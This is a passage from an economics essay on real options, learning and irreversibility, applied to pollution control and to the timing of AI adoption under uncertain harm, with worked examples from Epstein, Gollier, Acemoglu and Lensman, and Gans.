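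A financial option is easy to abandon because the share price moves whatever the holder does, everyone can see it, and the option usually has an expiry date. Adner and Levinthal contrast "wait and see" (learning by waiting) with "act and see" (learning by doing). *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) draws a similar distinction for project costs. Under "act and see", a failed prototype shows that a product did not work in that form by that date. It can't rule out that more time or another market would have saved the product, so there is always an argument for continuing, and the managers whose careers depend on the project will make it. Managers at one high-technology firm had a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the company had agreed to end them.

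Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the goals, deadlines and target markets in advance. The drawback is that the firm will abandon some projects that failed at their original purpose but turned up something promising. Commentators replied that these were problems of implementation. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that the trade-off is strategic, because efficient stopping rules conflict with the search for new possibilities.

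Releasing AI systems in stages creates a real option only if developers have already decided which results would end the programme, and would actually stop if they got them. Developers can argue over a bad safety test as much as over a failed prototype, since they can change the system and test it again, and no result proves that a safe version is impossible. If they would never stop, a calculation that assumes they would understates the risk of the early stages.

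The theory fits better when an ordinary company is deciding whether to use AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements in the technology. A pilot earns nothing at first but builds skills that make later deployment more profitable. A firm that waits spends nothing and learns nothing about its own operations. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how far AI has advanced and deploys only if that would be profitable.

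In one of Tewari's examples, deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the firm expects AI to become 80 percent more capable. If an installed system captures a fifth of the improvement, the pilot is the best choice, worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. If it captures four-fifths, deploying now is best, worth 0.358. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Greater uncertainty about future AI, with the same average improvement, can make both waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now. Faster expected progress can also favour delay, because a firm that commits today may be stuck with an outdated system. In a continuous-time version of the model without the pilot, the trigger for deployment includes McDonald and Siegel's factor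 b/(b − 1).

Tewari also asks firms to state which results would lead from a pilot to full deployment and which would end the pilot, which is close to Adner and Levinthal's condition. The pilot is attractive because the most the firm can lose is what it spends on the pilot. If the pilot also risked a disaster 1,000 times as costly as full deployment, a probability of about 1 in 19,000 would be enough to cancel its advantage over waiting.

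## When expecting to learn calls for less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the irreversibility effect for cases such as wild land, where today's choice affects later welfare only by adding or removing options. But many choices also change how rich people will be later, or how much harm will have built up by then. For those choices, expecting to learn can be a reason to take more risk today.

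### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a test for which way information pushes. A decision-maker chooses a today, then receives a signal about some unknown state of the world, and then chooses b. Let p stand for beliefs after the signal, with a probability pᵢ for each possible state zᵢ. The best that the decision-maker can then expect is

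J(a, p) = max over b of Σ pᵢ · U(a, b, zᵢ).

J_a is the increase in J from slightly more a. Better information raises the best choice of a if J_a is convex in p and lowers it if J_a is concave in p. If J_a is neither, some signals raise the best choice and others lower it.

The proof uses the fact that a better signal spreads out the beliefs the decision-maker might hold after seeing it, while their average stays equal to the prior. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function without changing their average raises the function's average value. So when J_a is convex in beliefs, a better signal raises the average value of increasing a, and the decision-maker chooses a higher a.

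Epstein's example of highways and farms passes the test. A planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved today and can pave more later, but can never turn a road back into a farm. If the planner later wants to pave more, having left an extra acre of farmland today doesn't affect later welfare. If the planner later wants more farmland than is left, the extra acre is worth its expected benefit, which is linear in the probabilities. J_a is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function, which makes it convex, so a planner who expects better information leaves more farmland. A signal affects today's choice only if it could change whether the planner later wants more farmland or less.

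Expecting to learn doesn't always lead people to save more. In another of Epstein's examples, someone divides a fortune between three periods and will get a signal about investment returns before the second. Expecting the signal makes the person save more in the first period if γ, the curvature of utility, is below 1, and less if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, it makes no difference. The irreversibility effect seems to imply that the person should save more whatever the value of γ, because money spent in the first period can't be recovered.

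Information gives the saver a reason to carry more money into the period when they can use it well. It also gives them a reason to save less, because it makes them better off later on average. With high curvature, extra money matters little to someone already well provided for, so the second reason outweighs the first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect is more widespread than economists had recognised, but agrees that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's example is the same as a high γ.

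### Pollution that later restraint can offset

In 1984, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont noticed that the effect can reverse when today's choice directly affects later welfare (recounted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000, *Scientific progress and irreversibility*). Greenhouse gases are an example, since today's emissions add to tomorrow's damage. Some economists had argued that the prospect of better climate science was a reason to cut emissions harder now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether those economists were right. Ulph and Ulph also derived a different condition under which the effect does hold.

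Their model is simple enough to solve by hand. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, write its welfare as

F(a) + G(b) − x · D(a + b),

where a and b are emissions today and later, F and G are the benefits of emitting, D is the damage from the total, and x is the unknown severity. The irreversibility is that b cannot be negative, because nobody can take the gas back out.

Suppose that the benefit of emitting is 10a − a²/2 today and 10b − b²/2 later, and that D is half the square of total emissions. The later planner emits until the benefit of another ton equals its expected damage, 10 − b = x(a + b). One more ton today then does damage of

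(a + 10) · x/(1 + x).

The fraction x/(1 + x) rises with x but flattens out, because a society that learns the damage is severe will cut its later emissions. A ton emitted today therefore does less damage on average when the planner will know x than when the planner must act on the average value of x.

If x is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds and the planner will never find out which, the best level of emissions today is 3.33. If the planner will find out before choosing b, it is 3.64, or 9 percent higher. Even after bad news the planner emits 1.8 later, so the ban on negative emissions never affects the choice. Gollier and colleagues consider this the realistic case. They think emitting too much today would force sharp cuts later, but that a society is unlikely ever to want emissions below zero.

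### Prudence against risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues ask whether economics supports the precautionary principle. As set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the principle is roughly that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective prevention where damage could be serious and irreversible. They compare two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects its scientists to learn more.

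In their model, people use a product that may turn out to be toxic. They use c₁ today and c₂ later, a share φ of today's use stays in their surroundings, and each unit of exposure costs them x in later consumption. They choose c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E[ max over c₂ of E[ v(c₂ − x(φc₁ + c₂)) ] ],

where the outer average is over the signals they may receive, and the inner one is over x once they have seen the signal.

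The result is easiest to derive for power utility, with later consumption including an amount W that people receive whatever they do. Let R = W − φc₁ be what remains of W after giving up φc₁, and let C = φc₁ + c₂ be total exposure. Later consumption is then R + (1 − x)C. If R doubles, the best C doubles too, so the best expected later welfare takes the form

J = g(p) · R^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where g(p) gathers everything that depends on beliefs. An extra unit of R is worth g(p) · R^(−γ). Early use lowers R, so the question is whether information raises or lowers the average of g.

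Information never lowers expected welfare, so J is convex in p. When γ is below 1, 1 − γ is positive, so g is also convex. Information then raises the marginal value of later resources, and people use less of the product today. When γ is above 1, 1 − γ is negative, so g is concave and people use more today. With logarithmic utility, the marginal value of R does not depend on beliefs, so information does not change how much people use today.

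For other utility functions, the comparison is between two standard measures. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. Better information makes society more cautious today if and only if

P ≥ 2A

at every level of consumption. For power utility, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues suggest an intuition. Better-informed people can expect to consume more later, which makes them worry less about the future, and A governs the strength of this wealth effect. But their later exposure will also swing more with the news, which is a risk worth saving against, and P governs that.

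The test is exact when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. For arbitrary risks, it works only within one family of utility functions, which includes the power, logarithmic and exponential forms. Gollier and colleagues prove that, outside that family, some risks and signals make people more cautious and others make them less so.

They also solve a numerical example. W is 100, φ is 0.9, and x is either 0.8 or 1.15 with equal odds, so that using the product is worthwhile only in the milder case. The table gives the best early use when people will learn nothing and when they will receive a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. In the last column they cannot choose a negative c₂ to remove what they have already released. (The values come from solving the model's equations. The article's text gives 4 instead of 2.3 in the first row.)

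| Curvature γ | No signal | Signal, past use reversible | Signal, past use irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Irreversibility reduces early use in every row of the table. At γ = 2, it cancels most of the increase that comes from expecting to learn, but early use is still slightly higher than it would be without a signal. Gollier and colleagues prove that when P is at least 2A, irreversibility can't overturn the case for caution. Below that level, irreversibility and expecting to learn can push early use in opposite directions. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they offer little help in choosing a row.

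### Extinction is not a loss of consumption

Jones's most cautious results assume utility curvatures of 2 and 3. In the toxic-product model, planners with these preferences would be less cautious if they expected to learn, at least while past use was reversible. If the same were true of extinction, the high curvature that makes one-shot models reject most AI risk would also make the prospect of safety research a reason to use more AI now.

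The result need not carry over to extinction risk, because it depends on how much survivors would value the consumption they lose. In the toxic-product model, everybody survives but early use leaves them poorer, and A and P describe how much that matters to them. After extinction, nobody is left to value consumption, and saving beforehand does not soften the loss. In Jones's models, the hazard affects welfare only through the probability of survival.

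Jones's first model has the same structure as the highways and farms example. Suppose the planner runs the AI for some years, learns the hazard, and then decides whether to continue. Welfare depends only on the total years of use, which can't be less than the years already run. By the bad-news principle, those early years matter only if the planner wants to stop after learning the hazard, and the resulting welfare loss is linear in the planner's probabilities. By Epstein's test, expecting to learn therefore reduces early use at all the curvatures Jones considers.

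With γ = 2 and equal odds on hazards of 1 and 2 percent, a planner who will never learn the hazard runs the AI for about 11 months. A planner who will learn it, and loses nothing by waiting, doesn't run the AI until the answer comes, and then runs it for either four and a half years or not at all. Expecting to learn makes this planner more cautious in the short run, although it has the opposite effect at the same curvature in the toxic-product example.

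Even when the danger is extinction, expecting to learn can call for less caution. In Jones's model, only total use counts, so a year of use now and a year of use later are perfect substitutes. Suppose instead that each year's use has its own benefits, as electricity does, and that the chance of extinction rises more than proportionally with cumulative use. If x · D(a + b) is the expected loss from extinction, this becomes the warming model, and the earlier calculation applies unchanged. A society that can count on cutting back after bad news can use the technology more today. Whether AI is more like Jones's stock of growth or a yearly service therefore matters more here than the value of γ alone.

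Many harms from AI would also be far less severe than extinction. If a badly designed system only made everyone poorer, the comparison of P with 2A would matter again, and a planner with γ = 2 could have a reason to deploy more before the evidence arrived.

And sometimes there is nothing to learn. Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher modelled a climate catastrophe that drives utility to zero forever and becomes more likely as pollution builds up. The planner doesn't know when the catastrophe will strike and gets no signal beforehand. According to Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, that kind of uncertainty has very little effect beyond raising the effective discount rate.

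### Prevention can be irreversible too

A society often can't recover the money it spends to avert a danger. If the danger turns out to be small, the spending was a mistake as permanent as paving over a farm, though usually much less serious. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers both kinds of mistake for pollution. The risk of lasting environmental damage is a reason to emit less while the science is unsettled, but the risk of wasting money on control equipment is a reason to invest less in control and so emit more. In an earlier version of Kolstad's model, as Pindyck describes it, faster learning lowers emissions today if prevention has no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

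Pindyck gives an example in which the cost of prevention is decisive. A government can make an unrecoverable payment of $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for good. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, an amount that changes at random with a volatility of 20 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which requires damage above $16 a ton, and has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government does better to wait until damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the ordinary cutoff. Pindyck found the same factor of 2 for investment.

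Damage that lasts longer weakens the case for delay. In Pindyck's formula, if the pollutant never decayed, the trigger would drop from $32 to about $21. The ordinary cutoff would also fall, to about $11, so the trigger would still be about twice as high. Adopting the policy commits the government to the entire cost at once, whereas waiting another month adds only one more month of emissions. Pindyck acknowledges that treating all of the cost as sunk may be extreme.

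Policies that a government can withdraw avoid much of this problem. Kolstad's companion article, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI development that a government can lift would be better than a ban that dismantles the industry, even if both give the same protection while they last.

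A simple example can help show how far sunk costs justify waiting when the danger is extinction. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be zero or 0.1 percent a year, and a society can remove it permanently by paying for a safeguard it can never resell. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration, and the discount rate is 2 percent, the whole future is worth 300 years of consumption. If the society had to buy the safeguard now or never, it would be worth buying at any price up to about 7.1 years of consumption.

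If the truth will be known in a year, however, waiting adds an expected loss of only 0.15 years of consumption from the extra danger, and it gives the society an even chance of not needing the safeguard. Waiting is then better for any safeguard that costs more than about 0.3 years of consumption. If the truth takes ten years to emerge, this break-even price rises to 2.3 years. Some expensive measures therefore pass the ordinary test but should still be delayed. Almost any actual safety measure would cost far less than 0.3 years of consumption, so the society should buy it immediately. If the possible danger is instead 0.001 percent a year, the break-even price for a one-year wait falls to about one day's consumption, and waiting may be better even for ordinary measures.

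Expecting to learn can also reduce spending on safeguards that work well. Salanié and Treich consider a firm that invests in protection before it learns the probability of an accident, then decides how much capital to expose. Protection is worth more when the expected loss, the accident probability multiplied by the exposed capital, is larger. If the benefits of capital have a curvature of 2, the firm responds to a higher probability by exposing less, and the expected loss rises only with the square root of the probability. If the probability is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent, the expected loss averages 11 percent less than if the firm had to plan on 5 percent throughout, so the firm has less reason to invest in protection. At a curvature below 1 the conclusion reverses, because learning that the probability is low leads the firm to expose so much capital that protection becomes more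 valuable. However, the model assumes limited losses, and a laboratory that could destroy far more than its own capital would leave most of the loss out of this calculation.

### Conditions for more and less caution

Salanié and Treich give a general treatment of all these cases and conclude that "ambiguity is the rule". For most payoff functions, whether better information raises or lowers today's choice depends on the details of the beliefs and the signal. The direction is consistent only for a restricted class of payoff functions, which includes all those that are linear in the unknown quantity. Within that class, better information shifts today's choice towards options that make later mistakes worse, because someone who expects to be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes.

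They also show how much the classical irreversibility effect depends on reversal being impossible. In the wild-land model, the land cannot be restored at any price. If restoration is possible but expensive, and becomes more expensive as the planner restores more land, the effect may disappear or reverse. Few environmental losses are as irreversible as the model assumes, but extinction is, which is a reason to expect the classical effect to hold better for extinction than in most of its original applications.

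The table assumes that the information arrives whether or not society uses the technology.

| Situation | Effect of expecting to learn on caution today |
|---|---|
| Today's choice matters later only through the options it leaves, and the risky choice is impossible to reverse | More caution |
| Harm reduces consumption, and γ is below 1 (P above 2A) | More caution, in the cases where the test is exact |
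| Harm reduces consumption, γ is above 1, and society would never want to undo past use | Less caution, in the same cases |
| Harm reduces consumption, γ is above 1, and bad news could make society want to undo past use | Either way |
| Danger rises more than proportionally with total use, and society can cut back later | Often less caution, as in the quadratic warming example |
| Prevention has a large sunk cost, and little danger accrues during the wait | Less prevention now |
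| Prevention is cheap or easy to withdraw, and the danger is extinction | Little reason to delay prevention |
| No possible signal would change the later choice | None |

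## Learning that comes with time: the case for gradual adoption

In one of the first economic models of AI to include learning, evidence about the danger arrives simply because time passes. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, circulated the model in 2023 and published it in 2024. Their planner decides at every moment which sectors should use a new technology, rather than choosing once between adopting and abstaining. The best plan is a slow rollout. In their main example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster.

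### A disaster that may not exist

Each sector can produce output O with the old technology or N with the new one. N grows at rate g_N and O at a lower rate g_O, whether or not anyone uses the new technology. The planner is risk-neutral, so welfare is output minus damage, discounted at rate ρ. ρ has to be above g_N, since otherwise the future would have infinite value.

The planner assigns a probability μ to the technology causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, with a hazard rate of λ. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of s · N a year, where s differs between sectors and is at least 1, so the damage at least cancels the output. The planner would then like to return every sector to the old technology, but each sector using the new one has a probability η of being stuck with it forever. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example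 of schools that can't withdraw language models even after finding that the models harm learning. Other harms they have in mind are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

Sectors can switch back and forth at no cost until the disaster. If η were zero, every sector would therefore adopt as soon as N exceeded O.

Each quiet year is mild evidence that no disaster is coming. If one is coming, the chance of a quiet interval of length dt is 1 − λdt. If none is coming, the interval is certain to be quiet. By Bayes's rule, the planner's belief after the interval is

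μ(1 − λdt) / (1 − μλdt),

which is lower than μ by about λμ(1 − μ)dt. The odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), follow a simpler rule and shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over t quiet years.

### Which sectors go first

A sector that uses the new technology gains N − O a year, but it runs a yearly risk of μλη that the disaster strikes and leaves it stuck. A sector that can go back to the old technology has a future worth O/(ρ − g_O). A stuck sector instead loses (s − 1)N a year, a loss that grows at the rate g_N and adds up to (s − 1)N/(ρ − g_N). The planner therefore uses the new technology in a sector when

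N − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (s − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

Writing z for O/N and solving for s gives a damage threshold. Sectors adopt if their s is below

s* = 1 + (ρ − g_N) · [(1 − z)/(μλη) − z/(ρ − g_O)].

As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so the threshold rises and sectors where it is more dangerous also adopt it. Adoption is gradual only because s differs across sectors. If s were the same everywhere, all sectors would switch on the same day.

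Adoption typically follows a convex path, slow at first and then faster, because the threshold depends on 1/μ. Halving the belief roughly doubles the excess damage the planner will tolerate, whether the belief falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. The belief itself falls ever more slowly in percentage points, but 1/μ grows almost exponentially. If the new technology pulls ahead very quickly, the threshold may rise at a slowing pace for a while, but it must accelerate eventually. (The 2023 working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman has this condition the wrong way round, and the published article corrects it.)

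Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is best "because this enables greater learning". In their model, though, evidence arrives at the same pace however many sectors adopt. Gradual adoption only keeps the most dangerous sectors from adopting while the evidence comes in. The adoption rule also depends only on today's belief, so a planner who expects to learn more next year makes the same choice today as one who does not.

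### The 40-year rollout by hand

The published example uses the same numbers as the working paper. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally productive. Acemoglu and Lensman try growth advantages of 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points for the new technology, based on a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 points to American growth. They set the prior probability of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). They also assume, without data, that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it and that s is spread evenly between 1 and 5.

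After 20 quiet years, the odds of a disaster have fallen from 0.25 to 0.092, so μ is 8.4 percent and μλη is about 0.0021. With slower growth, z is e^(−0.12), or 0.887. The two terms in the square brackets are 53.7 and 44.3, and their difference multiplied by 0.014 is 0.13. The threshold is therefore 1.13, and only about 3 percent of sectors are below it. By year 40, μ is 3.3 percent and z is 0.787. The terms are 260.8 and 39.3, the threshold is 4.10, and 78 percent of sectors have adopted. The table gives the whole path for the case in which no disaster occurs.

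| Year | Belief in a disaster | Adoption, new technology grows 2.6% | Adoption, new technology grows 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

By this calculation, adoption is complete after 43 years in the slower case and 59 years in the faster one, in line with the curves in the article.

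Suppose a one-shot planner had to choose each sector's technology today and could change it later only to retreat after a disaster. With slower growth, this planner would adopt the new technology immediately in about 62 percent of sectors and never in the rest. With faster growth, it would adopt the technology in every sector today. The sequential planner instead waits 18 years before using the technology in any sector with slower growth, and 9 years with faster growth.

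Learning shortens this long wait. In the slower case, a planner whose belief stayed at 20 percent whatever happened would start adopting only after 37 years, would have moved just 1 percent of sectors by year 40, and would never move more than 70 percent. The initial wait occurs because the new technology is hardly better than the old one at first, so using it gains little and still risks being stuck with it. Learning also lets the more dangerous sectors adopt later on.

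### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, it can be best to roll out a better technology more slowly. A year's delay forgoes only that year's gain, N − O, because the technology keeps improving in the meantime. The total loss from getting stuck is (s − 1)N/(ρ − g_N), which rises steeply as g_N approaches the discount rate, ρ. This total is 71 times the first year's loss with slower growth and 500 times with faster growth. As g_N gets close to ρ, adoption almost stops.

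Faster growth does speed up the start, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner. The faster case is in front until about year 22.

This result reverses if the discount rate is 5 percent instead of 4. The threshold formula then gives full adoption after about 36 years with slower growth and just under 32 with faster growth, so the better technology spreads sooner. The example is sensitive because 3.8 percent growth is so close to a 4 percent discount rate. The top of McKinsey's range would put growth at 5.6 percent, and Jones assumes 10 percent. The model cannot handle either without a higher discount rate.

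The assumption that damage grows with the technology also matters. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman instead hold damage at its initial size. Faster growth then speeds adoption, and the whole rollout is much quicker, because the technology eventually outgrows the harm. They defend the original assumption by arguing that more capable AI would do more damage if misused, which seems reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks. It is less clear that the damage would keep growing indefinitely, since a society might find defences.

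Acemoglu and Lensman also consider three other changes to the model. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output, faster growth speeds its adoption, though some delay may still be best. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the delay, even when the expected damage is small. If sectors differ in how productive the new technology is, rather than in how much damage it could do, the threshold depends on μ instead of 1/μ, and learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later. Adoption is still gradual under all three changes, but its path is not always convex.

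Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the article's example, the damage a firm bears is the square root of the damage to society. Full adoption then comes after about 30 years with slower growth and 40 with faster growth. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which might then be among the first to use it. A single tax rate for all sectors cannot correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox" that holds back adoption in the most dangerous sectors.

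### Risk neutrality and free evidence

Assuming risk neutrality understates how bad the disaster is. If it struck just after full adoption, half the sectors would be stuck, with damage averaging three times their output. The total damage would exceed everything the economy produced and keep growing. A risk-neutral planner counts this as a large but finite loss. With the utility functions in Jones's examples, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the planner would never let the last sectors adopt while such an outcome was possible. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to later work and acknowledge Jones's finding that it matters a great deal.

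The model also assumes that society learns without using the technology, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo class it as learning by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible once a few sectors have adopted it, but in the slower case no sector adopts for 18 years. If a disaster is coming, there is a 60 percent chance that it arrives within that time, and the planner would learn of it while nobody was using the technology or being hurt. It is hard to see where this evidence would come from, unless laboratories were testing the technology or other countries were using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption.

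### When the disaster is extinction

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society survives the disaster and can respond by moving half of the affected sectors back to the old technology. Extinction leaves nobody to respond, and its effect on the best plan depends on how the danger is connected to use of the new technology. The table compares three versions with the original model and with constant damage. All the dates are calculated from the numbers in the published example.

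| What the disaster does | Full adoption, slower growth | Full adoption, faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that grows with the technology | 43 years | 59 years |
| Damage that stays at its initial size | 21 years | 10 years |
| Extinction, whether or not anyone uses the technology | At once | At once |
| Extinction, if the technology is in use when the danger appears | 25 years | 14 years |
| Extinction, with a hazard only during use | 28 years | 12 years |

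In the original model, the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors adopt. If the disaster kills users and abstainers alike, abstaining gives no protection, so every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. The danger then works like a higher discount rate. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, show this effect for a fishery. If the fish stock may collapse completely at a constant hazard, the best policy is to catch more now, because fish left in the sea may never be worth anything. When heavier fishing raises the hazard, the best policy may be to catch more or to catch less. De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, likewise find that more pollution is optimal when a doomsday arrives at a constant hazard, whereas less is optimal when the same hazard brings a survivable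 jump in damage.

An AI that kills people who never built it is a strange reason to build it, however. (It makes more sense for a single country that expects others to go ahead regardless.) Suppose instead that the danger appears on a date that does not depend on use, but kills everyone only if the technology is in use at that time. A society that has abstained sees the danger, perhaps in an isolated test, and keeps the old technology for good. Now the planner has no reason to adopt gradually, because a single sector using the technology is enough to kill everyone. A partial rollout would carry all of the danger for part of the gain. The planner adopts everywhere once

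N − O > μλ · O/(ρ − g_O).

The right side is the expected loss of the old economy's whole future. It does not contain g_N, so faster growth shortens the wait before adoption from 25 years to 14.

Both dates are earlier than in the original model, so extinction looks like the milder disaster. This is because the model assigns a dead society zero welfare, while stuck sectors lose more than they produce for ever. De Zeeuw and Zemel note a similar oddity in their own model, where doomsday raises welfare if pollution is already bad enough. A more realistic calculation would count the value of being alive separately from output. If a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption, as in Jones's calibration, the waits lengthen to about 35 and 22 years, which are still shorter than in the original model.

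In the last version, the hazard exists only while society uses the technology. Quiet years without use are then no evidence at all, and the belief stays at 20 percent however long the planner waits. The planner still holds off, but only until the technology is good enough to justify the gamble, which happens when O/N has fallen to

1 − μλ/(ρ − g_N + λ).

At that point the new technology is 19 percent more productive than the old one in the slower case and 24 percent more productive in the faster one. The planner then adopts it everywhere, knowing no more about the danger than at the start, and accepts a 13 percent chance of extinction over the next 20 years. After adoption, the only evidence that the technology is safe is that extinction has not occurred.

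## Learning that requires using the technology: the case for earlier adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about the danger arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that society learns about the harm only by using the technology. A planner who abstains then learns nothing, so waiting loses its main advantage.

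### Harm that appears in proportion to use

In Gans's two-period model, the planner chooses in each period what share of the economy uses AI, from none to all of it. Full use brings a benefit b per period. If the AI is harmful, full use also does damage d, which is larger than b. Partial use scales both down. The planner's prior probability that the AI is harmful is μ, and the second period has weight β relative to the first.

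If the AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, the harm comes to light with probability x. A harmless AI never causes a false alarm. If no harm comes to light, Bayes's rule lowers the planner's belief from μ to

μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx).

The examples below use the illustrative values b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, which are not Gans's. A planner who will never learn anything adopts if b is larger than μd, which here means if μ is below 0.25.

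### When society can withdraw the AI

Suppose first that society can stop using the AI at no cost. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner continues only if the AI is harmless. The plan is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

which is positive when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb).

With the example numbers, the cutoff is 0.39. (The January 2024 preprint has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but its own payoff formula gives 0.39.) A planner with a prior between 0.25 and 0.39 therefore adopts AI everywhere despite expecting it to do more harm than good in the first period. At a prior of 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 70 percent chance of finding that the AI is safe, which makes the second period worth 0.63 on average.

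A small trial doesn't help this planner, who would abstain without new evidence. Only good news can change that decision, and a small trial provides very little of it. If a tenth of the economy uses the AI and no harm appears, the belief falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, still above the 0.25 threshold. The trial has to cover at least 22 percent of the economy before seeing no harm could lead the planner to continue. Beyond that point, each increase in use raises the plan's value, so the best choice is either full use or none.

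Gans gives the second period less weight than the first, but a trial may be short compared with the time afterwards in which society can use its results. If the second period has ten times the weight of the first, the cutoff rises to 0.79, so even a planner who is fairly sure that the AI is harmful should try it, provided that the trial would still reveal the harm and society could still withdraw.

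### When use is permanent

Now suppose that whatever share adopts in the first period has to keep using the AI in the second. If the planner expands to full use after hearing no bad news, the plan is worth

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what the planner would get without learning, by using x now and everything later. The second part is the gain from learning. With probability μx the planner discovers that the AI is harmful, which protects only the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. More use makes a discovery more likely but leaves less of the economy to protect, so the gain from learning is largest when half the economy adopts.

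The best share overall also depends on whether use is worthwhile in itself. It is

x = ½ + (b − μd) / (2βμ(d − b)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Full adoption is best only if μ is below about 0.15. At 0.20 the best share is 69 percent, and at 0.25 it is one half. Above about 0.29 the whole plan is worth less than never adopting, so the best share drops suddenly from about 41 percent to zero. (The preprint puts this upper limit at a level equivalent to 0.33. Its condition checks whether good news would persuade the planner to expand, but not whether the plan is better than abstaining.)

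When adoption is permanent, an optimistic planner therefore keeps the technology out of part of the economy, while a slightly pessimistic planner still adopts it in part of the economy to learn about it. The range of priors for which a pessimist adopts is much narrower than when use is reversible, and a longer future hardly widens it. Giving the second period ten times the weight of the first raises the range's upper limit only from 0.29 to 0.30. Accordingly, Gans's published 2025 abstract describes the case for faster adoption as "strengthened when AI adoption is potentially reversible".

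### Learning in a laboratory instead

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning". A laboratory finds the harm, if there is any, with a fixed probability λ, however little the rest of society uses the AI. When use is reversible, lab results don't affect the first decision, because the planner can correct it either way. When use is permanent, they are a reason to wait. A unit of AI adopted early gains b − μd at once, but with probability μλ the laboratory finds harm and that unit loses d − b in the second period. The planner adopts early only if

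μ < b / (d + βλ(d − b)).

The cutoff is about 0.15 with a perfect laboratory and 0.19 with one that detects half of all harms. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

| Prior that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent | Perfect laboratory, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
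| 0.24 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a planner with a prior of 0.28 must choose between testing an AI in a laboratory and trying it on the public. To be the better choice, the laboratory has to find about 84 percent of harms if use is reversible, but only 18 percent if use is permanent. Disagreements about pausing AI may therefore depend less on how well laboratories work than on whether society could withdraw a harmful system.

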